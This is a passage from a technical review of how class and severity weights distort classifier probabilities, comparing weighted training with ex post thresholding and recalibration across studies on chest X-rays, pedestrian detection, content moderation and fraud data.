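Caplin and colleagues tested this correction on pneumonia detection. They used 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of them labelled as pneumonia, and trained deep neural networks with weights equivalent to w = 1, 9 and 99. They scored each image by averaging the outputs of 80 networks that had not trained on it, sorted the images into ten groups by score, and compared each group's average score with the share of its images that showed pneumonia. The unweighted scores matched the observed rates. The weighted scores were too high by about as much as the formula predicts, and the correction made them match the observed rates again. The paper shows this agreement in plots rather than with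 a numerical calibration error.

Caplin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging 80 networks likely explains their good result. Single deep networks are often overconfident, and the correction removes only the distortion that comes from the weight, so any overconfidence the network would have had without the weight remains. They also prove when the correction works. The weighted model must be "loss-calibrated", meaning that replacing every occurrence of one output value with another cannot lower its weighted loss. Developers can check this on held-out data by comparing the corrected scores with observed frequencies.

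Some models hardly follow the formula. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees, on five data sets where the ratio of the common class to the rare one ranged from 1.9:1 to 70:1. Weights that balanced the classes raised the average calibration error (the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) only from 0.052 to 0.058. On the most unbalanced data set, a weight of about 70 would have greatly inflated an ideal model's outputs, but the error rose only from 0.008 to 0.009.

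A likely reason, at least for the random forests, is that Liu let the trees keep splitting until each final group contained training examples of only one class. A group of only positives outputs 1 whatever their weight. Applying the inverse formula to such a model would introduce an error rather than remove one.

The correction also failed when Liu rebalanced the data with SMOTE, a common method that creates synthetic members of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. For gradient boosting models trained this way, the average calibration error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Isotonic regression, which uses held-out data to learn a rising curve from outputs to observed frequencies, cut the error to 0.026. Liu's explanation is that SMOTE changes both how common the rare class is and what its members look like, while the formula accounts only for the first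 change. That is plausible, but the weak effect of the class weights suggests that the formula might have failed on these models even without synthetic examples.

Autor and colleagues extend the distortion formula and its inverse to any number of classes and to losses that give partial credit for some wrong answers. With more than two classes, some losses make it impossible to recover the probability of each class from the outputs. Suppose a detector distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists and empty road, and its loss gives full credit for either "pedestrian" or "cyclist" when one of them is present. The ideal outputs then depend only on the combined probability of the two. If the car later needs to treat cyclists differently, the team cannot recover the probability of a cyclist from the outputs. Ordinary class weights don't cause this problem, because each class keeps its own positive weight.

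Elkan recommends applying weights after training, without rebalancing the training data, based on an analysis of Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so rebalancing changes only their estimate of how common each class is. For decision trees, Elkan proves that one splitting rule produces the same splits whatever the class balance, and argues that similar rules behave almost the same way. Pruning, which removes branches after a tree has grown, is more sensitive to class balance. When one class is rare, it can leave a tree that gives the same answer for every input, so Elkan favours little or no pruning. The analysis does not cover neural networks, and the equivalence between weights and thresholds can fail for any model too simple to fit the true probabilities.

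### Counting severity twice

The inverse formula also puts a number on the double counting described earlier. Suppose a detector's developers train it with a class weight of 9, but the engineers who write the planner, the software that decides when to brake, take its outputs for probabilities and set the threshold at 0.1. A weighted output of 0.1 corresponds to

q = 0.1 / (0.1 + 9 × 0.9) = 0.1 / 8.2 ≈ 0.012.

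Braking at that probability makes sense only if a miss does 81 times as much harm as a false alarm, because the two factors of 9 multiply. Over 100 scenes with a true probability of 0.05, for instance, the car would brake every time, and the 95 needless stops would do 95 units of harm. Driving on every time would lead to 5 misses and 45 units of harm. Oversampling the images of people to balance the classes would multiply the implied ratio again, by the oversampling factor.

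The planner can use a weighted output safely if the planner's developers know the weight. For a weight of w and a cost ratio of r, the correct threshold is w/(w + r). When w and r are both 9, the threshold is 0.5. If the team later raises the cost ratio to 20, the threshold falls to 9/29, or 0.31. Even a weighted model therefore doesn't always need retraining when costs change, provided its outputs follow the formula.

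Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, measured the effect of counting costs twice on nine data sets from fraud detection, marketing, customer retention and credit scoring. They report savings on a scale where 1 means perfect decisions and 0 means doing no better than giving every case the same answer. Small neural networks trained with cost weights saved 0.40 at a threshold of 0.5, but only 0.13 at a threshold that also reflected the costs. Recalibrating their outputs before applying that threshold raised the savings to 0.36. Unweighted networks saved 0.41 with the same cost-based threshold, so the threshold itself was sound.

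The drop was much smaller for gradient boosting, with savings of 0.30 when the costs were counted twice and 0.32 when they were counted once. This fits Liu's finding that weights distort the outputs of tree ensembles relatively little. The costs in these data sets are financial, but the arithmetic would be the same for injuries.

### When severity differs from case to case

If the system can measure severity at run time, the threshold can vary with it. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment brings a benefit of $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

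t = (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

This gives a threshold of 0.15 for a $100 payment and 0.04 for a $1,000 payment. A car can likewise measure its own speed, so its planner could use a lower threshold on a fast road than in a car park, with the same unweighted detector in both places.

In Vanderschueren and colleagues' experiments, unweighted neural networks achieved savings of 0.41 with a separate threshold for each case, compared with 0.35 with a single threshold based on average costs. Developers can also build each example's training loss from its own cost matrix. *Proper Losses for Learning with Example-Dependent Costs* (Hepburn, McConville and colleagues, 2018) did this for credit risk and music genres, and achieved lower total costs than conventional cost-sensitive methods.

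But people often learn how severe a case was only afterwards. A platform's reviewers may grade the severity of harmful posts after reading them, so the training labels include grades but new posts arrive without them. For example, two kinds of post might each have a 0.1 probability of being harmful. Harmful posts of kind A are credible threats and those of kind B are mild insults, with losses of 20 and 2 respectively for leaving one up. Removing a harmless post of either kind has a loss of 1.

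| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost of leaving the post up | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Expected cost of removing it | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Cheaper decision | remove | leave up |
| Ideal output without weights | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ideal output with example weights | 0.69 | 0.18 |

An unweighted model of "harmful" is perfectly calibrated in this example but inadequate, because it gives both kinds of post the same output, so any threshold treats them alike. For one post of each kind, removing both has an expected loss of 1.8, leaving both up has an expected loss of 2.2, and removing only A has an expected loss of 1.1.

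One remedy is to weight each harmful example by its own miss cost. If m is the average miss cost among harmful posts of a given kind, the ideal output becomes qm/(qm + 1 − q). This is 0.69 for A and 0.18 for B, and a threshold of 0.5 then gives the right decision for both. Scott (2011), in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs*, proves the general result that as a model's example-weighted loss approaches its lowest possible value, so does the expected cost of its decisions. For cross-entropy, the proof requires extreme costs to be sufficiently rare, which is true of any severity scale with a maximum.

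However, the weighted output combines likelihood and severity in one number. A post with a 0.2 probability of harm and a miss cost of 9 would also score 0.69. The inverse formula can't separate the two, because it requires the miss cost, which nobody knows for a new post. If the platform changes how severely it rates threats relative to insults, it has to retrain the model.

The other remedy is to predict the severity grade as a separate output. Developers train an ordinary unweighted classifier to give probabilities for "harmless", "mild" and "grave", and the system removes a post when

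2 × P(mild) + 20 × P(grave) > 1 × P(harmless).

This also gives the right decision for both kinds of post and keeps the costs out of training. Suppose the three probabilities for a new post are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The expected cost is 0.74 for leaving the post up and 0.90 for removing it, so the system leaves it up. If the platform raises the cost of a grave miss from 20 to 30, the expected cost of leaving the post up rises to 1.04, and the system removes it without retraining. But the rule is sensitive to small errors in the probability of grave harm. At a cost of 20, overestimating that probability by 0.01 adds 0.2 to the estimated cost of leaving the post up.

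Developers could also predict severity as a number and multiply it by the probability of harm. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* identifies two problems with this approach. Probability and cost are usually related, so developers shouldn't use the overall average cost for every case. The examples with known costs are also unrepresentative. If reviewers grade only reported posts, and people report the worst ones most often, a model trained on those grades will overestimate the severity of the rest. The paper adapts a statistical correction for this bias from the economist James Heckman. On data from a 1998 data mining contest, its methods compared well with MetaCost, which relabels each training example with the decision that has the lowest expected cost and then trains on the new labels.

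Separate outputs are better when the costs may change or when people need to know why a score is high. Neither remedy makes up for a shortage of grave examples. Suppose a training set contains 100 harmful posts, 95 with a miss cost of 2 and 5 with a miss cost of 100. With example weights, those 5 posts carry 72% of the positive weight (500 of 690 units), so a few mislabelled ones could distort the whole model. A separate severity output would have to learn to recognise grave posts from the same 5 examples, but the team could at least compare its predicted rate of grave posts with the rate reviewers find.

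## Theory of when severity weights improve what a limited model learns

The equivalence between training weights and thresholds holds only if the model can output the right value for every input. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and each one affects the output for many inputs. A parameter change that raises a detector's output for a child at dusk may also raise it for a lamp post at noon. If the model cannot be right for every input, the weights influence which inputs it gets wrong, and a threshold applied after training cannot always undo that effect.

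Statisticians call a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities, and misspecified if none does. A shortage of data can also break the equivalence, because even a well-specified model learns slightly wrong parameters from a finite sample. (Large networks that can fit every training example have a different problem, since the weights may lose their effect as training continues.)

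### A boundary that no threshold can tilt

Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), construct an example with two input measurements, x₁ and x₂. Positive and negative cases are equally common. In both classes x₂ takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The other measurement, x₁, follows a bell curve with standard deviation x₂, centred on x₂ for positives and on −x₂ for negatives. The true probability that a case is positive works out as

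q = σ(2x₁/x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. At a cost ratio of 9, the system should act when q exceeds 0.1. Solving 2x₁/x₂ = log(0.1/0.9) gives the boundary

x₁ = −1.10 x₂.

This is a tilted straight line. A linear model, which scores each case by a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, can draw it.

Training with ordinary cross-entropy doesn't produce that line. The two classes are mirror images in x₁ and identical in x₂, so adding a multiple of x₂ to the score doesn't improve the unweighted fit, and the trained model scores cases by x₁ alone. With x₁ on the horizontal axis, its boundary is vertical, and changing the threshold moves the boundary left or right without tilting it.

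When x₁ = −0.5, the system should act if x₂ is 1, where the true probability is 0.27, but not if x₂ is 0.25, where it is 0.02. The unweighted model gives both cases the same score, so it gets one of them wrong at every threshold.

If a false alarm has severity 1 and a miss has severity 9, the unweighted model's expected harm under this distribution is 0.79 per case at a threshold of 0.5. Moving the vertical line to its best position reduces this to 0.41, and using the tilted line reduces it to 0.35. Adjusting the threshold therefore achieves most of the possible reduction, but it can't achieve all of it.

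The developers could get the same result without weights by giving the model x₁/x₂ as an input. The model could then reproduce the true probabilities exactly, and ordinary training with a threshold of 0.1 would be optimal.

### What the theorems assume

Finocchiaro and colleagues use the example to prove a general result about linear models trained with a symmetric proper loss such as cross-entropy. For any cost ratio other than 1, such training can fail to reach the lowest cost a linear model can achieve, whatever threshold is applied afterward. This can happen even if the lowest-cost boundary is a straight line. The theorem does not show how common these failures are.

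Some cost-weighted losses come with a guarantee. Weighted hinge loss gives a case with label y (+1 or −1) and score r a loss of

weight × max(0, 1 − yr),

with a weight of 9 for positives and 1 for negatives in this example. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss at true probability q changes with r at a rate of 1 − 10q. The best score is therefore +1 whenever q is above 0.1 and −1 whenever it is below. The loss requires only the correct decision from the model, whereas cross-entropy requires a probability.

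Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that as the weighted hinge loss approaches its minimum, so does the cost of the decisions. The proof has two main assumptions. Some model in the class must make the lowest-cost decision for every input, and models in the class must be able to get arbitrarily close to outputs of exactly +1 and −1. A linear model with a squashed output satisfies the second assumption by making its slope steeper. The theorem does not ensure that training will find the minimum.

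Weighted cross-entropy needs a much stronger assumption, because its ideal output is a specific inflated number for each input, such as 0.69 for a true probability of 0.2. A linear model may be unable to produce all those numbers, and its closest fit to them can shift the boundary. The proof therefore assumes that the parameters that give the right boundary are also the only ones that minimise the weighted loss. It also assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Weighted cross-entropy is always convex for linear models.

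A counterexample with four kinds of case shows why the stronger assumption matters. Two kinds each make up 45% of the data, and the other two each make up 5%. The costs put the correct threshold for acting at 0.3. A linear model could decide correctly in all four kinds, but the one that minimises weighted cross-entropy gets a rare kind wrong because the common cases dominate the fit. The true probability for that kind is 0.42, so the system should act. It doesn't, because the weighted model outputs 0.48, just under the usual cut-off of 0.5 for such models. This error makes the overall cost about 6% higher than necessary.

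In this example, lowering the weighted model's threshold to 0.4 would correct the decision without changing the others. Developers therefore have reason to tune the threshold of a weighted model too, rather than leaving it at 0.5.

Weighted hinge loss avoids this problem because it does not estimate probabilities. A team that uses it therefore has to retrain when the cost ratio changes and cannot use the same output to choose between gentle and hard braking.

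### Costs on four data sets

Finocchiaro and colleagues also trained linear models on their synthetic example and on three public data sets from the UCI machine learning repository. German Credit has two outcomes, with a cost ratio of 5. The student data (drop out, stay enrolled or graduate) and the diabetes data (none, pre-diabetic or diabetic) each have three outcomes, with costs from 1 to 5 depending on which outcome is mistaken for which. The "hinge-type" loss in the table extends weighted hinge to any cost matrix. For the "tuned" column, the researchers multiplied the unweighted model's class scores by randomly chosen values and kept the values that did best on validation data. The table gives average costs over 100 repetitions, and lower is better.

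| Data set and sample size | Unweighted | Unweighted, then tuned | Weighted cross-entropy | Hinge-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 500 | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| German Credit, 1,000 | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| Students, 500 | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| Students, 4,424 | 0.639 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.584 |
| Diabetes, 500 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.716 |
| Diabetes, 253,680 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.675 |

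Putting costs in the loss helped most clearly on German Credit, where both cost-weighted losses beat the tuned model by about 0.06 with 500 samples, several times the standard error. On the full student data, only the hinge-type loss clearly helped. Weighted cross-entropy has one weight per class, based on the average cost of getting that class wrong, so it cannot penalize one wrong answer for that class more than another. On the small diabetes sample, the differences were within the noise, and on the full data set the tuned model had the lowest cost.

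Replacing the linear model with a four-layer network nearly closed the gap on German Credit, as the theory predicts for a more flexible model. The tuned model scored 0.614, weighted cross-entropy 0.602 and the hinge-type loss 0.608. The diabetes results went against this prediction, with 0.754 for the tuned network and 0.652 for the hinge-type one. Tuning made no difference there, and the unweighted network scored higher (worse) than the unweighted linear model even on its own training data. Poor training is a more likely explanation than a limit on what thresholds can achieve.

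These experiments may overstate the advantage of weighting. In the synthetic example at a cost ratio of 5, the lowest possible cost is 0.30 with a tilted line and about 0.355 with a vertical one. The hinge-type loss reached 0.304 with 10,000 samples, but the tuned linear model reached only 0.391, so better training or a better search could have closed part of the gap. The researchers also don't report ordinary ex post weighting with calibrated probabilities. In Vanderschueren and colleagues' experiments, cost-based thresholds on unweighted networks saved about as much as cost weights did.

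### Fitting probabilities first or training on the decision

Operations researchers have studied the same choice for decisions such as how much stock to order. A shop can fit a demand distribution to past sales without considering costs, then use the distribution and the costs to calculate the best order. Or it can choose the distribution's parameters so that the resulting orders would have cost the least on those past sales. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compare these approaches in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. Ex post weighting corresponds to the first approach, and a severity-weighted loss is a rough version of the second.

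The measure of performance is regret, the extra expected cost of a decision compared with the best possible one. Regret varies with the data a shop happens to collect. When the model is well-specified and data are ample, the regret from fitting first is "stochastically dominated" by the regret from training on the cost, meaning that fitting first is no more likely to exceed any given level of regret. If 20 in 100 shops that train on the cost have regret above $1,000, then at most 20 in 100 shops that fit first do. The share is also no higher for fitting first at $100 or $10,000, so fitting first doesn't achieve a better average by raising the risk of very large losses.

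The reason is that fitting the distribution uses the data more efficiently than training on the cost. The shop fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy. With a correct model and a large sample, this estimates the parameters as precisely as standard theory allows. Training on the cost gives parameter estimates that vary more from sample to sample.

When the model is misspecified, the ranking of the two methods reverses. As data accumulate, regret settles at a fixed level above zero. That level is never higher for training on the cost than for fitting first, because training on the cost selects the parameters that lead to the lowest-cost decisions, even if they describe demand poorly.

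Taken literally, the earlier result implies that the preferred method switches as soon as the model is even slightly wrong. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) criticise this jump and analyse finite samples instead. They find that fitting the model first makes large regrets less likely when the model is nearly right, while training on the cost does so when the model is clearly wrong.

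A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the amount of data matters. Suppose that with n training examples the average regret is 0.010 + 2/n for fitting first and 0.002 + 6/n for training on the cost. The constants come from misspecification and the other terms from sampling noise. Fitting first has lower regret with 200 examples (0.020 against 0.032), the two are equal at 500, and training on the cost has lower regret with 5,000 (about 0.003 against 0.010). More data therefore strengthens the case for a cost-based loss when the model is misspecified.

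Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing the model's error with the sampling noise. Fitting first is best when the error is much smaller than the noise, and training on the cost works better than fitting first when the error is much larger. When they are similar, neither method is always better, although training on the cost had the lowest regret in their stock-ordering simulations. They also prove that some kinds of misspecification have almost no effect on decisions, so misspecification alone does not justify a cost-based loss.

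These results apply to severity weights only by analogy. The theorems assume smooth costs, a decision that can vary continuously (such as an order quantity), and a single best parameter setting. A choice between braking and driving on is not continuous, and a deep network usually has many equally good parameter settings. The integrated method also minimises the decision cost directly, while weighted cross-entropy minimises a substitute that can put the decision boundary in the wrong place.

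### What recalibration can and cannot repair

A team with a trained model needs to know which of the model's poor decisions come from badly scaled probabilities and which come from distinctions it never learned. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) splits regret into these two parts.

The two cases from the linear example illustrate the split. Suppose a detector outputs 0.08 for each of 200 scenes. The true probability of a person is 0.27 in 100 of them and 0.02 in the other 100, so 29 scenes contain a person. The costs are still 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm.

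| Decision | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Drive on in all 200, because 0.08 is below 0.1 | 29 × 9 = 261 |
| Brake in all 200, after recalibration to 0.145 | 171 × 1 = 171 |
| Brake only in the scenes with a probability of 0.27 | 73 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 91 |

Recalibration saves 90 because the observed frequency of 29 in 200 is above the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no decision rule based only on the model's output can do better than thresholding the recalibrated probability. If the observed frequency never falls as the output rises, moving the threshold works equally well.

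The remaining 80 comes from grouping scenes that need different decisions. Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same output. It can be large even in a perfectly calibrated detector, such as the earlier one that output 0.05 for every scene.

Both parts have formulas. Let C be the cost of a miss plus the cost of a false alarm, t the correct threshold, c the observed frequency in a group and V its grouping loss. Then, per case,

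calibration regret = C × |c − t| if the uncorrected decision is wrong for the group as a whole, and 0 otherwise

grouping regret ≤ (C/2) × (√(V + (c − t)²) − |c − t|).

For the 200 scenes, the first formula gives 0.45 per scene, which is the same total of 90. The second gives an upper limit of 88, close to the actual 80. Grouping loss causes the most regret when c is near the threshold. With the same spread around an average of 0.6, the two halves would have probabilities of 0.725 and 0.475. Both are far above 0.1, so braking would be right in every scene and the grouping regret would be zero.

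Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the split on hate-speech detection, using six pre-trained models, 14 data sets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Their estimate of calibration regret closely predicted how much isotonic recalibration would help (r² = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). Standard calibration-error scores predicted this very poorly, because a model can be badly calibrated at probabilities where calibration doesn't affect any decision.

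More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Retraining a model's last layer produced larger gains, as did "stacking", which trains a second model on the inputs and the original model's output. Stacked boosted trees needed about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Recalibrating separately within different regions of the input space took less computing time but gained less. The estimate of grouping regret explained about half of the variation in these extra gains, while accuracy-type and calibration scores explained a tenth or less.

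All these methods aim to improve probabilities, and none uses a severity-weighted loss. A high grouping regret is therefore a reason to give the model more information or flexibility, but doesn't by itself show that severity weights would help. Severity weights are most likely to help when the team cannot enlarge the model, for example because it must run on a small processor in the car.

### Checks before adding weights

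An engineer with an unweighted model can first recalibrate it on held-out data and measure the expected harm from its decisions at the correct threshold. If this removes most of the excess harm, retraining is unlikely to help much more. Otherwise, the engineer can divide the cases with outputs near the threshold by speed, distance, lighting or other recorded conditions. If groups with similar outputs have very different observed frequencies, the model has grouping loss. The simplest remedy may be a new input, like x₁/x₂ in the linear example, or separate recalibration for each condition.

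If these steps fail, the engineer can train weighted candidates and compare them with the recalibrated model. Each candidate needs its own tuned threshold and several training runs, and the final comparison should use total severity-weighted error on data not used for tuning. The engineer can also repeat the comparison with half of the training data. If going from half to all of the data reduces this error for the weighted model but not for the unweighted one, misspecification is a plausible cause.

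Engineers can check some of the assumptions, such as whether a loss is convex, from its formula, and whether a model is calibrated, on held-out data. But Finocchiaro and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify whether the model class contains the lowest-cost boundary. Verifying this, checking whether weighted cross-entropy would find the boundary, and measuring exactly how misspecified a model is all require the true probability for every input. Tests for grouping loss can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, because the estimator that Perez-Lebel and colleagues use detects only part of the variation. If two kinds of scene differ only in ways the data doesn't record, the estimator will treat them as one group, no matter how different their risks are.

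## Controlled experiments comparing weighted and unweighted training

A fair test of severity weights trains the same model on the same data with and without them, and lets the unweighted model take severity into account after training. Autor and colleagues ran such a test on medical and everyday images, and the unweighted models performed better, even on the weighted loss.

### Chest X-rays and everyday photographs

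The medical task used 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label, either a disease or "no finding". Autor and colleagues trained 121-layer neural networks to give a probability for each label. In five of them, every pneumonia image counted 99 times as much in the loss as any other image. In the other five, all images counted equally, and the researchers applied the 99-to-1 ratio to the finished probabilities, using the formula for a weighted model's ideal output that turned 0.2 into 0.69 in the earlier example. They scored all ten models on the same test images with the same 99-to-1 loss.

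Weighted training gave an average weighted loss of 0.805, and ex post weighting gave 0.749, which is 7% lower. Ex post weighting had the lower loss in every run and after every pass through the training data.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three other diseases and with weights that balanced all the classes. They also ran it with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In the table's utility columns, each correct classification counts for the weight of its class, so higher is better.

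| Emphasised class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
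| All X-ray classes balanced | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had the lower average loss in all seven comparisons. In six of them, its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The exception was infiltration, where the average losses differed by only 1.4%. Infiltration was the most common of the four diseases, appearing in about 10% of the training images, compared with 0.3% for pneumonia.

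Weighted and unweighted training differed less in their decisions than in their probabilities. Utility was the same to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration, and almost the same for cats. The 6% gain in utility for pneumonia is uncertain because the test set probably contained only about 55 pneumonia images, each with a very large weight. The most cautious interpretation is that weighted training made the probabilities worse without improving the decisions.

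Weighted training did beat unweighted models whose outputs the researchers left unadjusted, which is unsurprising because those outputs ignored the costs. But many teams make this same comparison, and it would lead them to conclude that severity belongs in the loss. For example, *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compares ordinary and cost-weighted models, both with a decision threshold of 0.5. Such a design can show that using the costs helps, but not that the loss is the best place to use them.

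### Why heavy weights might weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two effects of the loss function. The loss determines what the model should output given what it has learned, and how much the model gains by learning to tell cases apart. A weighted loss specifies the right output but can greatly reduce the gain from learning to tell cases apart.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and a model outputs the same value for every case in a group where half the cases are positive. With more training, it could learn to split the group into two halves with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The first row of the table shows how much this split would reduce the average loss. The second row shows the reduction for a group with a true probability of 0.01 that splits into halves with true probabilities of 0.005 and 0.015. In each column the two class weights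 average 1, so only their ratio differs between columns.

| What the model learns to tell apart | Unweighted | Weighted 9 to 1 | Weighted 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 from 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.0034 |
| 0.005 from 0.015 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0014 |

With weights of 99 to 1, the reward for distinguishing 0.3 from 0.7 is about 25 times smaller than without weights. The ideal weighted outputs for the two halves are 0.977 and 0.996, and the model was already outputting 0.990 for the whole group, so separating the halves adds little reward. With weights of 9 to 1, the reward falls by less than two-thirds.

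The second row complicates this explanation. At a cost ratio of 99 the decision threshold is 0.01, and near that probability the weighted loss rewards learning roughly as much as the unweighted loss does. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can increase the reward at extreme probabilities. The reward shrinks mainly for distinctions that would not change the decision, such as that between 0.3 and 0.7, which are both far above 0.01. The explanation therefore works only if learning these distinctions also helps the network near the threshold. That is plausible, because the same layers process every image, but the experiments did not test it.

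Sampling noise could also explain part of the result. The training set contained roughly 190 pneumonia images, and at 99 to 1 they carried nearly a quarter of the total weight, so a few unusual or mislabelled ones could distort the model. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical argument, that equal weights give the most precise estimates when the data are equally noisy. They object that, if this were the explanation, the unadjusted unweighted outputs should also have won, but they lost. This objection is weak, because unadjusted outputs score badly on a weighted loss however well the model has learned. The CIFAR results are better evidence that rarity isn't the full explanation, since cats were as common as every other class in that dataset.

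The experiments have other limits. Autor and colleagues used each run's best score on the test images, which inflates the results for both methods, although the gap between them on the pneumonia task didn't depend on this choice. Apart from the class-balancing weights, they tested only one ratio, and the table above suggests that a ratio of 9 would do less damage. They also mention earlier work on a two-class version of the pneumonia task, which found an effect in the same direction but too small to matter much in practice. Many safety components make two-class decisions like this. The networks were also large and flexible, so the results are weak evidence about small models, where weights should in theory be most likely to help.

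### Losses for uncertain costs

Cross-entropy may not be the best loss for the unweighted model either. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) derive losses for use when the exact costs are unknown. They report that one family, the Beta losses, beats cross-entropy on misclassification cost, accuracy, squared error and AUROC.

To see how a Beta loss works, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. A false alarm then costs t and a miss costs 1 − t, where t is also the correct decision threshold. With a cost ratio of 9, for instance, t is 0.1 and the costs are 0.1 and 0.9. If experts disagree about the ratio, t has a range of possible values, described by a probability density w(t). When a person is present and the detector outputs p, the system misses that person at every threshold above p. When nobody is present, it raises a false alarm at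 every threshold below p. The expected cost is therefore

loss if a person is there = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from t = p to 1

loss if nobody is there = ∫ t w(t) dt, from t = 0 to p.

The slope of this loss with respect to p is (p − y) × w(p), where y is 1 for a person and 0 otherwise. Komisarenko and Kull use the Beta distribution for w, whose two parameters set the most plausible threshold and the uncertainty around it. Setting both parameters to 1 makes every threshold equally likely and gives squared error. As both parameters approach 0, the loss approaches cross-entropy.

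A class weight of 9 multiplies the loss of every positive example by 9, whatever the model currently outputs, which raises the ideal output above the true probability. In a Beta loss, the factor w(p) depends only on the output and is the same for both classes. The loss stays proper, so the ideal output is still the true probability, but w(p) changes where on the probability scale accuracy matters most.

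Komisarenko (2026), in *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, gives more detail on the experiments. The first round compared 63 Beta losses under 99 cost scenarios on six two-class image tasks, such as telling ships from cars. Komisarenko added noise to the images until accuracy fell below 90%, because a very accurate model outputs mostly values near 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold hardly affects its decisions. The loss built from the same cost distribution as the test was rarely the best and often wasn't even competitive. Beta(25, 25) was the most reliable choice, ranking among the ten best losses in 53% of the scenarios.

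Beta(25, 25) is symmetric, so it treats misses and false alarms alike, and it puts most of its weight on thresholds within about 0.07 of 0.5. Severity affected only the decision threshold. These results therefore challenge cross-entropy as the default loss, but they are consistent with Autor and colleagues' view that severity can be left until after training.

A second round compared Beta(25, 25) with cross-entropy and two other common losses over 20 runs per data set. It covered the six noisy tasks and three medical ones, in which one class was about 3.5 times as common as the other. Komisarenko first recalibrated every model with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number. Beta(25, 25) had higher accuracy and AUROC than cross-entropy on all six noisy tasks. For ships and cars, accuracy rose from 0.831 to 0.852 and AUROC from 0.913 to 0.929. But cross-entropy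 had the higher AUROC on all three medical tasks. Across all nine tasks, Beta(25, 25) was significantly better than cross-entropy in a rank test on accuracy and cross-entropy loss, but not on AUROC or squared error.

The advantage was also greatest when the two errors had similar costs. On a pneumonia data set, with plausible thresholds centred on 0.1, training with the Beta(25, 25) loss led to a misclassification cost 3% higher than training with the best of the other losses.

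The formula suggests that training would do little to correct a detector that confidently overlooked a pedestrian, which is a further drawback for safety work. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes a standard classifier's raw score by y − p. Beta(25, 25) multiplies that push by a factor proportional to p²⁵(1 − p)²⁵. At an output of 0.3, the factor is about 1% of its value at 0.5, and at 0.1 it is practically zero.

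### Average costs and individual costs

Class weights give every miss the same importance, although some misses do far more harm than others. In *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues tested how much this matters on the nine fraud, marketing, customer-retention and credit data sets described earlier. In fraud detection, for example, missing a fraudulent payment costs its full amount, while an investigation costs a fixed 10. They trained each model once with each example's own costs and once with the average costs. The table shows the savings for weighted cross-entropy on the same scale as before, where 1 is perfect.

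| Model | Savings, average costs | Savings, individual costs | AUROC, average costs | AUROC, individual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Neural network | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

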